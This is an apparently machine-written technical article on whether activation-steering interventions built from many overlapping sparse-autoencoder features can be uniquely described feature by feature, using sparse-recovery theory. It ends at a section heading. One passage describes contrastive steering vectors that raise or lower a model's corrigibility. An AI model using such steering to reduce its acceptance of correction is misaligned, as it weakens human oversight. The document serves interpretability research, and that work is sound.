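# Whether steering with many overlapping features at once can still be described feature by feature

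## What it means to describe an intervention by its features

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers use it to make a model more or less willing to flatter, refuse or accept correction, and to find out what a particular internal quantity does. Many of them describe an intervention in terms of *features*, which are directions in the model's internal space with labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". They say that the intervention raised one feature or lowered another. When an intervention involves dozens or thousands of features whose directions overlap, rather than a single feature, it is no longer obvious that such a description is the only correct one, or that it predicts anything.

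### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of n numbers, called the *activation*, which later layers use as input. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers and n = 2,304 (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2* technical report, 2024).

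A model seems to represent far more than 2,304 concepts. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept is a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a network fits in more such directions than the space has dimensions, because the directions need only be almost at right angles to one another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on both. Superposition causes *interference*, which means that changing one feature disturbs the reading of others. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, each 72 degrees from the next. If two neighbouring features are both on at strength 1, projecting the activation onto either direction returns 1.31 instead of 1, because the other direction contributes the cosine of 72 degrees, 0.31. These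 errors stay tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large stock of recorded activations. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets every result below a threshold to zero. That leaves m non-negative numbers f₁, …, fₘ, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, turns these numbers back into an approximation of x:

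x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on non-zero coefficients. For *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) penalised the number of non-zero fᵢ directly and rescaled every dᵢ to length 1 after each training step. The *dictionary* is the n-by-m matrix D whose columns are the dᵢ. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, consisting of the direction dᵢ, its activation fᵢ and any label people have given it.

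Such a dictionary is *overcomplete*, meaning that m is larger than n. The smallest SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained have m = 16,384, about seven times the dimension of Gemma 2 2B, and the largest have about a million features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of 2024. If there are more concepts than dimensions, a dictionary of concept directions needs more entries than dimensions. Having many specialised entries also means that each activation needs only a few of them. In the Claude SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so features can leave up to 35 per cent unexplained.

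To label a feature, a person or another language model reads texts on which the feature is strongly active and writes down what they have in common. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses an automatic version, in which one model writes the description and its score depends on how well a second model can use it to predict the feature's activations on example texts. A label therefore summarises when a feature is active, and only an intervention can show how pushing along dᵢ changes the model's output.

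### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of one decoder direction dᵢ to the activation x, giving x + αdᵢ, where α is the *steering coefficient*. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does this with α = 5 at each token the model generates. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the addition to the prompt tokens as well.

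*Clamping* sets a feature to a chosen value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. The SAE first splits the activation into its reconstruction x̂ and an error term e = x − x̂. The experimenter then overwrites fᵢ with α, runs the decoder on the edited list, and adds e back unchanged. Almost everything cancels, and the model receives

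x + (α − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Clamping is therefore also an addition along dᵢ, by an amount that varies from token to token and is zero where the feature is already at α. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude began to identify as the bridge. When they clamped an "errors in code" feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. The encoder never outputs negative numbers, so this second setting never occurs when the SAE encodes ordinary text.

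A third method uses no dictionary. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For corrigibility, a question might ask whether the model consents to a change that makes it use more slang. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, take the difference between the two activations at the letter, and average the differences over all the questions. They then add the resulting *steering vector*, times a multiplier, at every token after the prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and fell to 0.45 with −1. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes as a limitation that the method adds the same vector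 however much of the behaviour is already present, whereas a clamp adjusts for the current value.

A *dense intervention* is a steering vector built from, or described by, many dictionary directions at once. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* builds some by adding the unit directions of a set of features, all with the same coefficient. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses sets of 20 features to steer models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Contrastive vectors also tend to take many features to describe, because each prompt activates a few features of its own, and an average of differences over hundreds of prompts can contain any feature that was active on any of them, with a positive or negative sign.

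### The recipe and the vector the model receives

Suppose someone picks coefficients c = (c₁, …, cₘ) and adds v = Dc to the activation. The list c is the recipe, and v is the vector the model receives. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on x + v. The SAE is not part of the model, and the later layers have no access to the list c. If two recipes have the same sum Dc, the model passes through the same states and assigns the same probabilities to every next token. They are one intervention with two descriptions, and no experiment on the model's behaviour can favour either. (For clamps the coefficients differ between tokens, and the argument applies at each token separately.)

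A claim about what changed in the model has to rest on v, not on the experimenter's knowledge of which features went in.

Two recipes have the same sum exactly when their difference z satisfies Dz = 0. These differences form the *null space* of D, which has dimension at least m − n because D maps m coefficients to only n numbers. For Gemma 2 2B with a 16,384-feature SAE, there are therefore at least 16,384 − 2,304 = 14,080 independent ways to change the description without changing the intervention. With a million-feature SAE (2²⁰ entries), there are at least 1,046,272. Researchers still work with dictionaries of these sizes on this model, as in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) opens with the general fact that a linear system with more unknowns than equations typically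 has infinitely many solutions.

Even an intervention on a single feature, such as "raise feature i by one", can be described in more than one way. Any 2,304 other dictionary directions that are linearly independent span the space, so some combination of them equals dᵢ, and the same intervention can be described without mentioning feature i. Anyone would prefer the one-term description to one with up to 2,304 terms, but that preference is a rule about descriptions, not a property of the vector. By the same reasoning, a dictionary that spans the space can describe every vector exactly, including one drawn at random. The existence of a feature-level description is therefore no evidence that a steering vector has anything to do with the features named.

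This ambiguity is easily confused with another, which comes from the model rather than the dictionary. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that the model can receive two different vectors and behave alike, because its later layers barely respond to some directions. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added random unit vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The output's trait scores hardly changed, with an average standardised difference of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the common 0.2 threshold for a small effect. But the random vectors need not lie in directions that the later layers ignore, so the test mainly shows that trait classifiers are insensitive to modest additions. The paper's formal argument also relies on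 a linear approximation for small pushes. The dictionary ambiguity needs no approximation, because changing the feature coefficients along the null space of D leaves v itself unchanged, at any strength and in any model.

### The smallest example

Three features in a plane are enough to see the problem. Let their directions be unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

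The three directions sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. Raising features 1 and 2 by one each therefore adds the same vector, (½, √3/2), as lowering feature 3 by one. The null space has dimension 3 − 2 = 1 and consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves the resulting vector unchanged. Levine notes that small networks trained to store more features than they have dimensions arrange their features in triangles like this one, as well as in opposite pairs and pentagons.

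Suppose the features had the hypothetical labels "legal language", "apology" and "slang". The same vector could be described as making the model more legalistic and more apologetic, or as suppressing slang. People would draw different conclusions from these descriptions, for instance about side effects, yet both fit the vector equally well.

A rule can select one description. Different rules select different ones:

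| Rule | Coefficients on features 1, 2, 3 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest features, either sign allowed | 0, 0, −1 | Lower feature 3 by one |
| Fewest features, no negative coefficients | 1, 1, 0 | Raise features 1 and 2 by one |
| Smallest sum of squared coefficients | ⅓, ⅓, −⅔ | Raise 1 and 2 a little, lower 3 by more |

The second row matters in practice because SAE encoders don't allow negative coefficients. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found a case similar to the triangle, but with two features, in a Gemma Scope dictionary. The two feature directions have a cosine of −0.82, so a reduction in one feature looks like an increase in the other.

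Most people prefer the description that uses the fewest features. For ordinary activations this is reasonable: if the superposition hypothesis is right, only a few features are active on any token, so a short description is a reasonable guess at what produced the activation. But even then, the rule may not pick out a single description. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem does not establish whether a particular trained dictionary has this problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that accurate reconstruction alone cannot decide between different explanations of the same activations. *Superposition Without Interference?*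 (2026) notes that how few features are few enough depends on how strongly their directions overlap.

The rationale is even weaker for a steering vector, because an experimenter sets its coefficients by hand or computes it as a difference of averages, rather than getting it from a handful of features becoming active on a piece of text. The vector's shortest description may still be the most useful one, but that needs a separate argument.

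### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is whether a steering vector has only one description in a given dictionary D that is sparse enough to count, and whether that description is stable under small errors. The answer depends on the geometry of D, so theorems can provide part of it and measurements of trained dictionaries can provide the rest.

A description could be useful for prediction without being unique. Let E(v) be the change in the model's output when it receives v. People who describe interventions by their features mostly hope that joint effects are sums of single ones, so that E(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂) is close to E(c₁d₁) + E(c₂d₂). If E were exactly linear, every combination of features that produces v would predict the same total effect. The null space would then not affect prediction, though it would still leave the interpretation open. But the later layers are not linear.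 In the triangle, testing "lower feature 3 by one" tests the intervention itself, while separate tests of features 1 and 2 predict the result only if their effects add. Whether the effects of single features predict the joint effect therefore has to be measured.

The labels raise a separate difficulty because they come from ordinary text, and steering often pushes activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to clamp a feature outside the range observed in the SAE's training data to get interesting results. They suspect that this is because they changed one feature at a time, while several related features would normally be active together. At a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Dense interventions can move activations far from normal even with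 modest coefficients, since k directions at right angles, each with coefficient c, add up to a push of length c√k, about 4.5c for 20 features, and longer if the directions partly align. Some single-feature pushes are just as large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* applies a coefficient of −1,000 in a Qwen model whose activations have an average length of 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the generated text, so in the generated text the push is longer than the typical activation it modifies. The paper distinguishes a label that names the conditions under which a feature is active from one that names a direction along which behaviour changes. The third question is whether a label of the first kind also works as the second when the push is that strong.

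## Theory: how much overlap between features a unique description allows

Two descriptions of the same steering vector differ by a vector z in the null space of the dictionary D. If each description uses at most k features, z has at most 2k non-zero entries, because only features used in at least one description can appear in the difference. So a second description of the same size can exist only if the null space contains a non-zero vector that sparse. In some dictionaries, every non-zero vector in the null space involves many features. Signal processing researchers worked out how many in the early 2000s.

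### The smallest set of features that cancels out

The *spark* of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals the zero vector. In the triangle of the previous section, no two directions lie on one line, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3. A dictionary that contains a direction and its exact opposite has spark 2. Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent, so the spark cannot exceed n + 1, which is 2,305 for Gemma 2 2B.

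Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, prove that a description with k < spark(D)/2 features is the only one that sparse. Let c be such a description and let c′ be a different description of the same vector, with k′ features. Their difference is a non-zero member of the null space, so it has at least spark(D) non-zero entries. It also has at most k + k′. Therefore

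k′ ≥ spark(D) − k > k

and c′ is longer than c. The inequality also gives the length of the nearest rival. If the spark is 2,305, any other description of a 20-feature steering vector needs at least 2,285 features.

The condition cannot be weakened. Some null-space vector has exactly spark(D) non-zero entries, which can be split into two halves, as equal as possible. D maps one half to some vector v and the other half to −v, so the first half and the negative of the second half are two descriptions of v. Once k reaches spark(D)/2, each half has at most k entries, so v has two descriptions with k or fewer features. For the triangle, such a split gives the descriptions "raise features 1 and 2" and "lower feature 3". Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, credits this necessary and sufficient condition to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026)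 proves it in the equivalent form spark(D) > 2k.

The guarantee still holds if coefficients must be non-negative, as in an SAE encoder, because this constraint only removes candidate descriptions. However, the guarantee can then be stricter than necessary. In the triangle, raising features 1 and 2 by one each is the only description of the resulting vector that uses at most two features and no negative coefficients. Steering vectors built from differences usually need both positive and negative coefficients, so the constraint usually can't be applied to them.

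The spark is very hard to compute because every known general method searches through sets of columns, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten.

### From overlapping pairs to a guarantee

The *mutual coherence* of D is much easier to compute. For unit vectors it is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions:

μ = max |dᵢᵀdⱼ| over all i ≠ j

A computer can easily check all of the roughly 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features. Because μ uses the absolute value of the cosine, the largest overlap in the previous section's pentagon is between directions two steps apart, whose cosine is −0.81, rather than between neighbours. So μ is 0.81.

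Mutual coherence μ gives a lower bound on the spark: spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The proof uses Gershgorin's circle theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix using the sizes of its entries.

1. Pick any p columns of D and put their inner products in a p-by-p matrix G, with Gᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀdⱼ. The diagonal entries are 1, and every other entry lies between −μ and μ.
2. Suppose the p columns are dependent. Then some non-zero list of coefficients a gives a₁d₁ + … + aₚdₚ = 0. Taking the inner product of this sum with each column in turn gives Ga = 0, so zero is an eigenvalue of G.
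3. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies in a circle around some diagonal entry, whose radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. All the circles here have their centre at 1, so one of them can contain zero only if its radius is at least 1. (To see this directly, let aᵢ be the largest entry of a in absolute value. Row i of Ga = 0 reads aᵢ = −Σ Gᵢⱼaⱼ, summed over j ≠ i. Dividing by aᵢ leaves ratios of size at most 1 on the right, so the row's off-diagonal entries must have absolute values summing to at least 1.)
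4. That row has p − 1 off-diagonal entries, none larger than μ in absolute value. Hence (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, which means p ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

So no dependent set has fewer than 1 + 1/μ columns. Intuitively, the other directions have to cancel dᵢ completely, and each can contribute only a little. Together with the spark theorem, this shows that a description is the only one that sparse whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

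According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), Donoho and Huo first proved a result of this kind for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen extended it to every dictionary. Tropp says the Gershgorin argument is essentially due to Donoho and Elad.

| Mutual coherence μ | ½(1 + 1/μ) | Largest k with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
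| 0.8 | 1.13 | 1 |

Equivalently, guaranteeing a unique description with k features requires μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is ⅓ for two features and about 0.026 for twenty. Mayne and colleagues found a pair of features with a cosine of −0.82 in a Gemma Scope dictionary, so μ is at least 0.82 for that dictionary, too high to give a guarantee for two or more features.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) applies these ideas to autoencoders that keep only the k largest values of the encoder's output. It omits the factor ½ from the uniqueness bound. The triangle shows why the factor is needed, because its μ is ½ and the misprinted bound would therefore allow three features, even though some vectors described with two features can also be described with one.

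They also prove a condition under which the encoder finds the right features in one pass, by taking the k directions with the largest inner products with the activation. For positive coefficients, this is guaranteed to work if kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest coefficient to the largest. With μ = 0.1, the condition allows five features of equal strength, but only two if the weakest is half as strong as the strongest. The uniqueness bound allows five in both cases, so a description can be unique without a guarantee that the encoder will find it.

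### Overlap with a group of features

One unlucky pair can set μ for a dictionary with millions of other pairs. The *Babel function*, which Tropp calls cumulative coherence, is a finer measure. It adds up the overlaps between one feature and a group of p others, and takes the worst case:

μ₁(p) = max Σ |dᵢᵀdⱼ|, where j runs over a set of p features that does not include i, and the maximum is over all i and all such sets

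By definition, μ₁(1) = μ, and μ₁(p) is at most pμ. For a trained dictionary, μ₁(p) is simple to compute by adding up each feature's p largest absolute overlaps with other features and taking the highest total.

The Gershgorin argument applies directly to this function. If p columns are dependent, some row of G has off-diagonal entries whose absolute values sum to at least 1, so μ₁(p − 1) ≥ 1. If μ₁(2k − 1) < 1, then no 2k columns are dependent, and any description with k features is the only one with k or fewer.

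Suppose each feature has one close relative at a cosine of 0.5 and overlaps with every other feature by at most 0.03. The mutual coherence μ is then 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness for only one feature. The Babel function μ₁(p) is at most 0.5 + 0.03(p − 1). This stays below 1 up to p = 17, so the guarantee extends to nine features. Tropp gives a more extreme case, an infinite set of decaying signals in which signals i and j overlap by β to the power |i − j|. With β = 0.2, the bound from μ covers two signals, while the Babel function never exceeds 0.5 and covers any finite number. The Babel function's advantage disappears when features come in larger families. If one feature has three relatives at a cosine of 0.35, μ₁(3) is at least 1.05, and the guarantee again covers only single features.

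Tropp gives a condition, stricter than the one for uniqueness, under which two standard algorithms find the sparsest description. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best matches what is still unexplained and then refitting all the coefficients. *Basis pursuit* looks for the exact description with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Both find the sparsest description if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. In the example with one close relative per feature, this condition fails at k = 2, although descriptions with up to nine features are unique.

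### What the best possible dictionary allows

If the guarantee covers so few features because some pairs in trained dictionaries overlap badly, better training might extend it. The possible improvement is limited, because a large number of directions in n dimensions must overlap to some extent. *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential* (Murdock and Lucey, 2020) applies the uniqueness bound to image-recognition networks and describes the trade-off. A larger dictionary can represent more data accurately, but its directions are closer together and easier to confuse.

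The Welch bound makes this precise. Let G now be the full m-by-m matrix of inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to m. At most n of them are non-zero, because the columns have only n dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when the total is spread evenly over n eigenvalues of m/n each, so it is at least m²/n. The same number is also the sum of all the squared entries of G. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − n)/n for the m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their average square is therefore at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), and the largest entry cannot be below the root of the average square:

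μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

For Gemma 2 2B, with n = 2,304, a dictionary of 16,384 features has μ ≥ 0.0193, so the uniqueness bound covers at most 26 features. With 65,536 features, μ is at least 0.0205 and the limit is 24. The limit stays at 24 for larger dictionaries, because the Welch bound only rises towards 1/√n = 1/48 as m grows. The actual limits may be lower, because only a dictionary in which every pair of features overlaps equally reaches the Welch bound, and such a dictionary may not exist for a given n and m.

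The bound is much less restrictive when a dictionary is barely overcomplete. With m = n + 1, it is 1/n, and the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the triangle, reach it. In 2,304 dimensions, this overlap would guarantee that a description using up to 1,152 features is unique, but the dictionary would have only 2,305 directions.

*Superposition Without Interference?* uses an SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with 20 active at each token. Guaranteeing a unique description with 20 active features requires μ below 0.0256, only a quarter above the Welch bound. The paper's training penalty lowers the sum of squared overlaps, the quantity in the derivation above. But the average overlap can be low even when a few pairs of features are very similar, and μ is determined by the most similar pair.

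### Beyond the guarantee

A description with more features than the uniqueness bound allows may still be unique. Ordinary SAE codes often exceed the bound too. Templeton and colleagues reported that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in their Claude SAEs. Guaranteeing uniqueness for 300 features would require μ below 1/599. By the Welch bound, a dictionary of 34 million features could reach that only in a space of at least roughly 355,000 dimensions, about 150 times as many as in Gemma 2 2B. If exceeding the uniqueness bound proved that a description was ambiguous, ordinary interpretations of SAE features would be in as much doubt as descriptions of dense steering.

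Whether a description is still unique beyond the bound depends on the dictionary and on k. The table lists the cases in order for n = 2,304 and a dictionary with the largest possible spark, n + 1.

| Number of features k | Exact descriptions with k features |
|---|---|
| Below ½(1 + 1/μ), so at most 26 when m = 16,384 | All are unique, and μ is enough to prove it |
| From there to n/2 = 1,152 | All are unique, but proving it requires the spark |
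| 1,153 to 2,303 | Almost all are unique, with exceptions |
| 2,304 or more | None is unique |

A low μ does not ensure a high spark. In a dictionary of 2,304 spikes, each non-zero at a single position, and 2,304 complex sinusoids, each spike overlaps with each sinusoid by exactly 1/48. Bruckstein and colleagues give a stronger bound for pairs of orthonormal bases like this one, under which every description with fewer than 1/μ = 48 features is unique. Uniqueness fails at 48 features, because 48 evenly spaced spikes of equal height add up to the same vector as 48 evenly spaced sinusoids of equal strength. The spark is therefore 96, far below 2,305, the largest possible in 2,304 dimensions.

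For random dictionaries, the bound from μ is much too low. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.12 by a rough estimate, so μ guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions with up to four features. Yet with probability 1, any 2,304 of those directions are linearly independent. The spark is then 2,305, so every description with up to 1,152 features is unique, almost 300 times as many features as μ guarantees.

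Bruckstein and colleagues show a similar gap with a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. Its mutual coherence of 0.424 guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions with one feature, while its spark of 101 guarantees it for descriptions with up to 50. For each number of features, they generated 100 vectors with randomly chosen features and coefficients. Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both recovered the original features for every number up to 26. The researchers conclude that mutual coherence reflects a worst-case view and recommend looking for results that avoid it.

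Trained dictionaries fall somewhere between these examples, but nobody can compute their spark to find out where. Exact dependencies among a few columns would be a coincidence, since a tiny change to one column generally removes them. Lai, Li and Mondo (2016), in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization*, note that many random models typically produce dictionaries with the largest possible spark. But training does not choose columns at random, and it may well produce columns that almost cancel.

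*The Sparsity Gap* randomises the choice of features instead of the dictionary. It finds that a vector built from a random set of features, with coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution, is unlikely to have another description as sparse, even when the number of features is nearly proportional to n. The 48 evenly spaced spikes are a very unusual choice among all sets of 48. The result is somewhat reassuring for someone who steers with an arbitrary mixture of features. It is less relevant to someone who picks twenty features because their labels are all about the same topic, since the directions of those features may overlap the most.

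### More than half as many features as dimensions

When k exceeds n/2, the spark theorem can no longer guarantee that every description with k features is unique. Lai and colleagues give an example with 128 directions in 64 dimensions. Any 65 of these directions are linearly dependent, so the null space contains a vector with at most 65 non-zero entries. Splitting 65 non-zero entries into groups of 50 and 15 gives two descriptions of the same vector, one with 50 features and one with 15.

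Such cases are rare, however. Lai and colleagues prove that, in a dictionary with spark n + 1, almost every choice of coefficients on a given set of k < n features produces a vector with no other description that uses k or fewer features. In three dimensions, for example, each pair of features spans a plane, and two different planes meet in a line. A vector built from features 1 and 2 can also be built from features 3 and 4 only if it lies on the line where their planes meet. A finite dictionary produces finitely many such lines, so a point chosen at random in a plane has probability zero of falling on any of them. In n dimensions, the spans of two sets of k features meet in a space of dimension 2k − n when the two sets together span the whole space, and this is smaller than k as long as k < n. *Sparse Recovery with Oversampling Ratio Greater than One Half* (2017) derives 2k − n as an upper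 limit on the dimension of the set of ambiguous vectors.

"Almost every" refers to coefficients that vary continuously, and experimenters often choose round or equal ones. Here are four unit vectors in three dimensions, any three of which are independent:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (½, ½, √½), d₄ = (½, ½, −√½)

If features 1 and 2 are added with equal non-zero coefficients, the resulting vector can also be described with features 3 and 4, because d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄. If the coefficients are unequal and both non-zero, the vector has no other two-feature description. Adding several features with the same coefficient, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* does, could therefore produce an exception that random coefficients would miss. However, this dictionary was built to satisfy that equation, and a trained one would satisfy an equation like it exactly only by accident.

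Descriptions that produce almost the same vector are more of a concern. The vector d₁ + 0.99d₂ has only one description with two features, but 0.995(d₃ + d₄) is only 0.007 away, so an error that small is enough to make the two descriptions indistinguishable. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) starts from the observation that finding sparse descriptions is in general unstable under noise.

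The theorem also depends on the spark. Lai and colleagues prove a version for dictionaries with a lower spark that replaces n with spark(D) − 1. If three features cancelled exactly, that version would cover only single features.

The usual algorithms may fail to find a description even when it is unique. Lai and colleagues show that for k between n/2 and n, basis pursuit fails on some sets of features for at least one pattern of signs, whatever the sizes of the coefficients. They had more success with a procedure that guesses that the features with the k largest coefficients are the active ones, minimises the total size of the other coefficients, and repeats. In tests on random 64-by-128 dictionaries, this procedure recovered vectors with more than 32 features, while basis pursuit failed well before 32.

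### As many features as dimensions

At k = n, a description is no longer unique, because any n independent directions can describe any vector exactly. A dictionary of 16,384 columns contains more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ sets of 2,304 columns, and if all these sets are independent, each gives an exact description of the same steering vector. Asking for the fewest features may not reduce the number of descriptions. Tropp points out that the vectors with an exact description of fewer than n features fill only a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces, so a typical vector has no such description. Its shortest exact descriptions all have n features, and there is one for each independent set of n columns.

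Whether this applies to a steering vector depends on how the experimenter made it. A sum of twenty dictionary directions is exactly sparse, and it may well have no other description of that length even in a dictionary with a high μ. There is no reason to expect a contrastive vector to lie in one of those special subspaces, and it also includes any SAE reconstruction error that averaging does not cancel. A list of a few dozen features can therefore only approximate a contrastive vector, and other short lists may approximate it equally well.

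## Theory: when a small error leaves the description intact

The uniqueness theorems apply to exact descriptions. A short list of features only approximates a contrastive vector, and the vector itself is an average that would differ slightly with another set of prompts. If nearly equal vectors can have very different descriptions, these small errors can change which features the description lists.

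### How much a dictionary shrinks sparse vectors

Suppose that c and c′ each use at most k features, and that Dc and Dc′ are a distance ε apart. The difference c − c′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to a vector of length ε. If D never shrinks such a sparse vector by much, c and c′ must be close together. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a number that measures this. The *restricted isometry constant* δₖ is the smallest number for which

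(1 − δₖ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖c‖²

holds for every c with at most k non-zero entries, where ‖c‖ is the length of c, the square root of its sum of squares. If any k features were at right angles to one another, δₖ would be zero. Applying the left-hand inequality to c − c′ gives

‖c − c′‖ ≤ ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

whenever δ₂ₖ is below 1. With ε = 0, this is Candes and Tao's uniqueness result: two descriptions of the same vector with at most k features each must be identical. With δ₂ₖ = 0.5, the coefficients can differ by at most 1.4ε, and with δ₂ₖ = 0.99 by at most 10ε.

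The spark only shows whether some sparse combination cancels exactly, while δ₂ₖ also reflects combinations that almost cancel. In the previous section's example with four directions in three dimensions, d₁ + 0.99d₂ and 0.995(d₃ + d₄) are almost the same vector, but their coefficient vectors are about 2 apart. Here δ₄ = 1, so the inequality does not limit how much two-feature descriptions of nearly the same vector can differ.

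A large δ₂ₖ doesn't always mean that coefficients are hard to tell apart, because the constant measures how much combinations of features stretch as well as how much they shrink. For example, if every pair among 20 unit directions has a cosine of 0.1, adding all 20 with coefficient 1 gives a vector whose squared length is 58, compared with 20 for orthogonal directions, so δ₂₀ is at least 1.9. But no combination of these directions loses more than a tenth of the squared length it would have if they were orthogonal, and their coefficients are easy to tell apart. Features about one topic could fail the condition in this harmless way.

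### Recovering the coefficients

The inequality compares two known descriptions. The usual way to find a description is basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute coefficients. When the steering vector contains an error of length up to ε, basis pursuit minimises this sum over all coefficient vectors ĉ for which Dĉ is within ε of the steering vector.

Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, prove that, without error, basis pursuit recovers every description with at most k features if

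δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

Earlier proofs required δ₂ₖ to be below 0.414, then 0.472, then 0.497. No proof can raise this threshold above 1/√2 (about 0.707) for all k. For any higher threshold and large enough k, Cai and Zhang construct a dictionary that satisfies it and a sparse vector that basis pursuit fails to recover. According to *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009), Davies and Gribonval had already found such failures at 1/√2.

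Cai and Zhang's theorem also covers vectors that are only roughly sparse. Let v = Dc + e, where e has length at most ε and c may have any number of non-zero coefficients. Let T be the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients except the k largest. Under the same condition on δ₂ₖ,

‖ĉ − c‖ ≤ Aε + BT/√k

A and B depend only on δ₂ₖ:

| δ₂ₖ | A, which multiplies the error in v | B, which multiplies the tail T/√k |
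|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 367 | 155 |

Guessing zero for every coefficient gives an error of ‖c‖, so the bound is informative only when it is below ‖c‖. Even with δ₂ₖ = 0 and no tail, this requires ε to be below about 0.35‖c‖, or ε² to be below about an eighth of ‖c‖². The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35 per cent of the variance in activations unexplained. If the same share of a steering vector's squared length were unexplained, the bound would be uninformative for any dictionary. Averaging over prompts may cancel part of that error, but how much has to be measured.

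Restricted isometry is sufficient for basis pursuit to work, but not necessary. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) gives the exact condition. In every non-zero null-space vector z, the k largest absolute values must add up to less than half the sum of all the absolute values. Moving from c to c + z can lower the sum of absolute coefficients only on the features that c uses, of which there are at most k, and by no more than the sum of z's absolute values there. On all other features, the sum rises by the full absolute values of z's entries. Under this condition the total therefore always rises, so c is the minimum.

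In the triangle, z = (1, 1, 1). Each entry is a third of the total, which is less than half, so basis pursuit recovers any description with one feature. It can fail with two features, because two entries make up two thirds of the total. For example, it replaces "raise features 1 and 2 by one" with "lower feature 3 by one".

### One close pair and the whole dictionary

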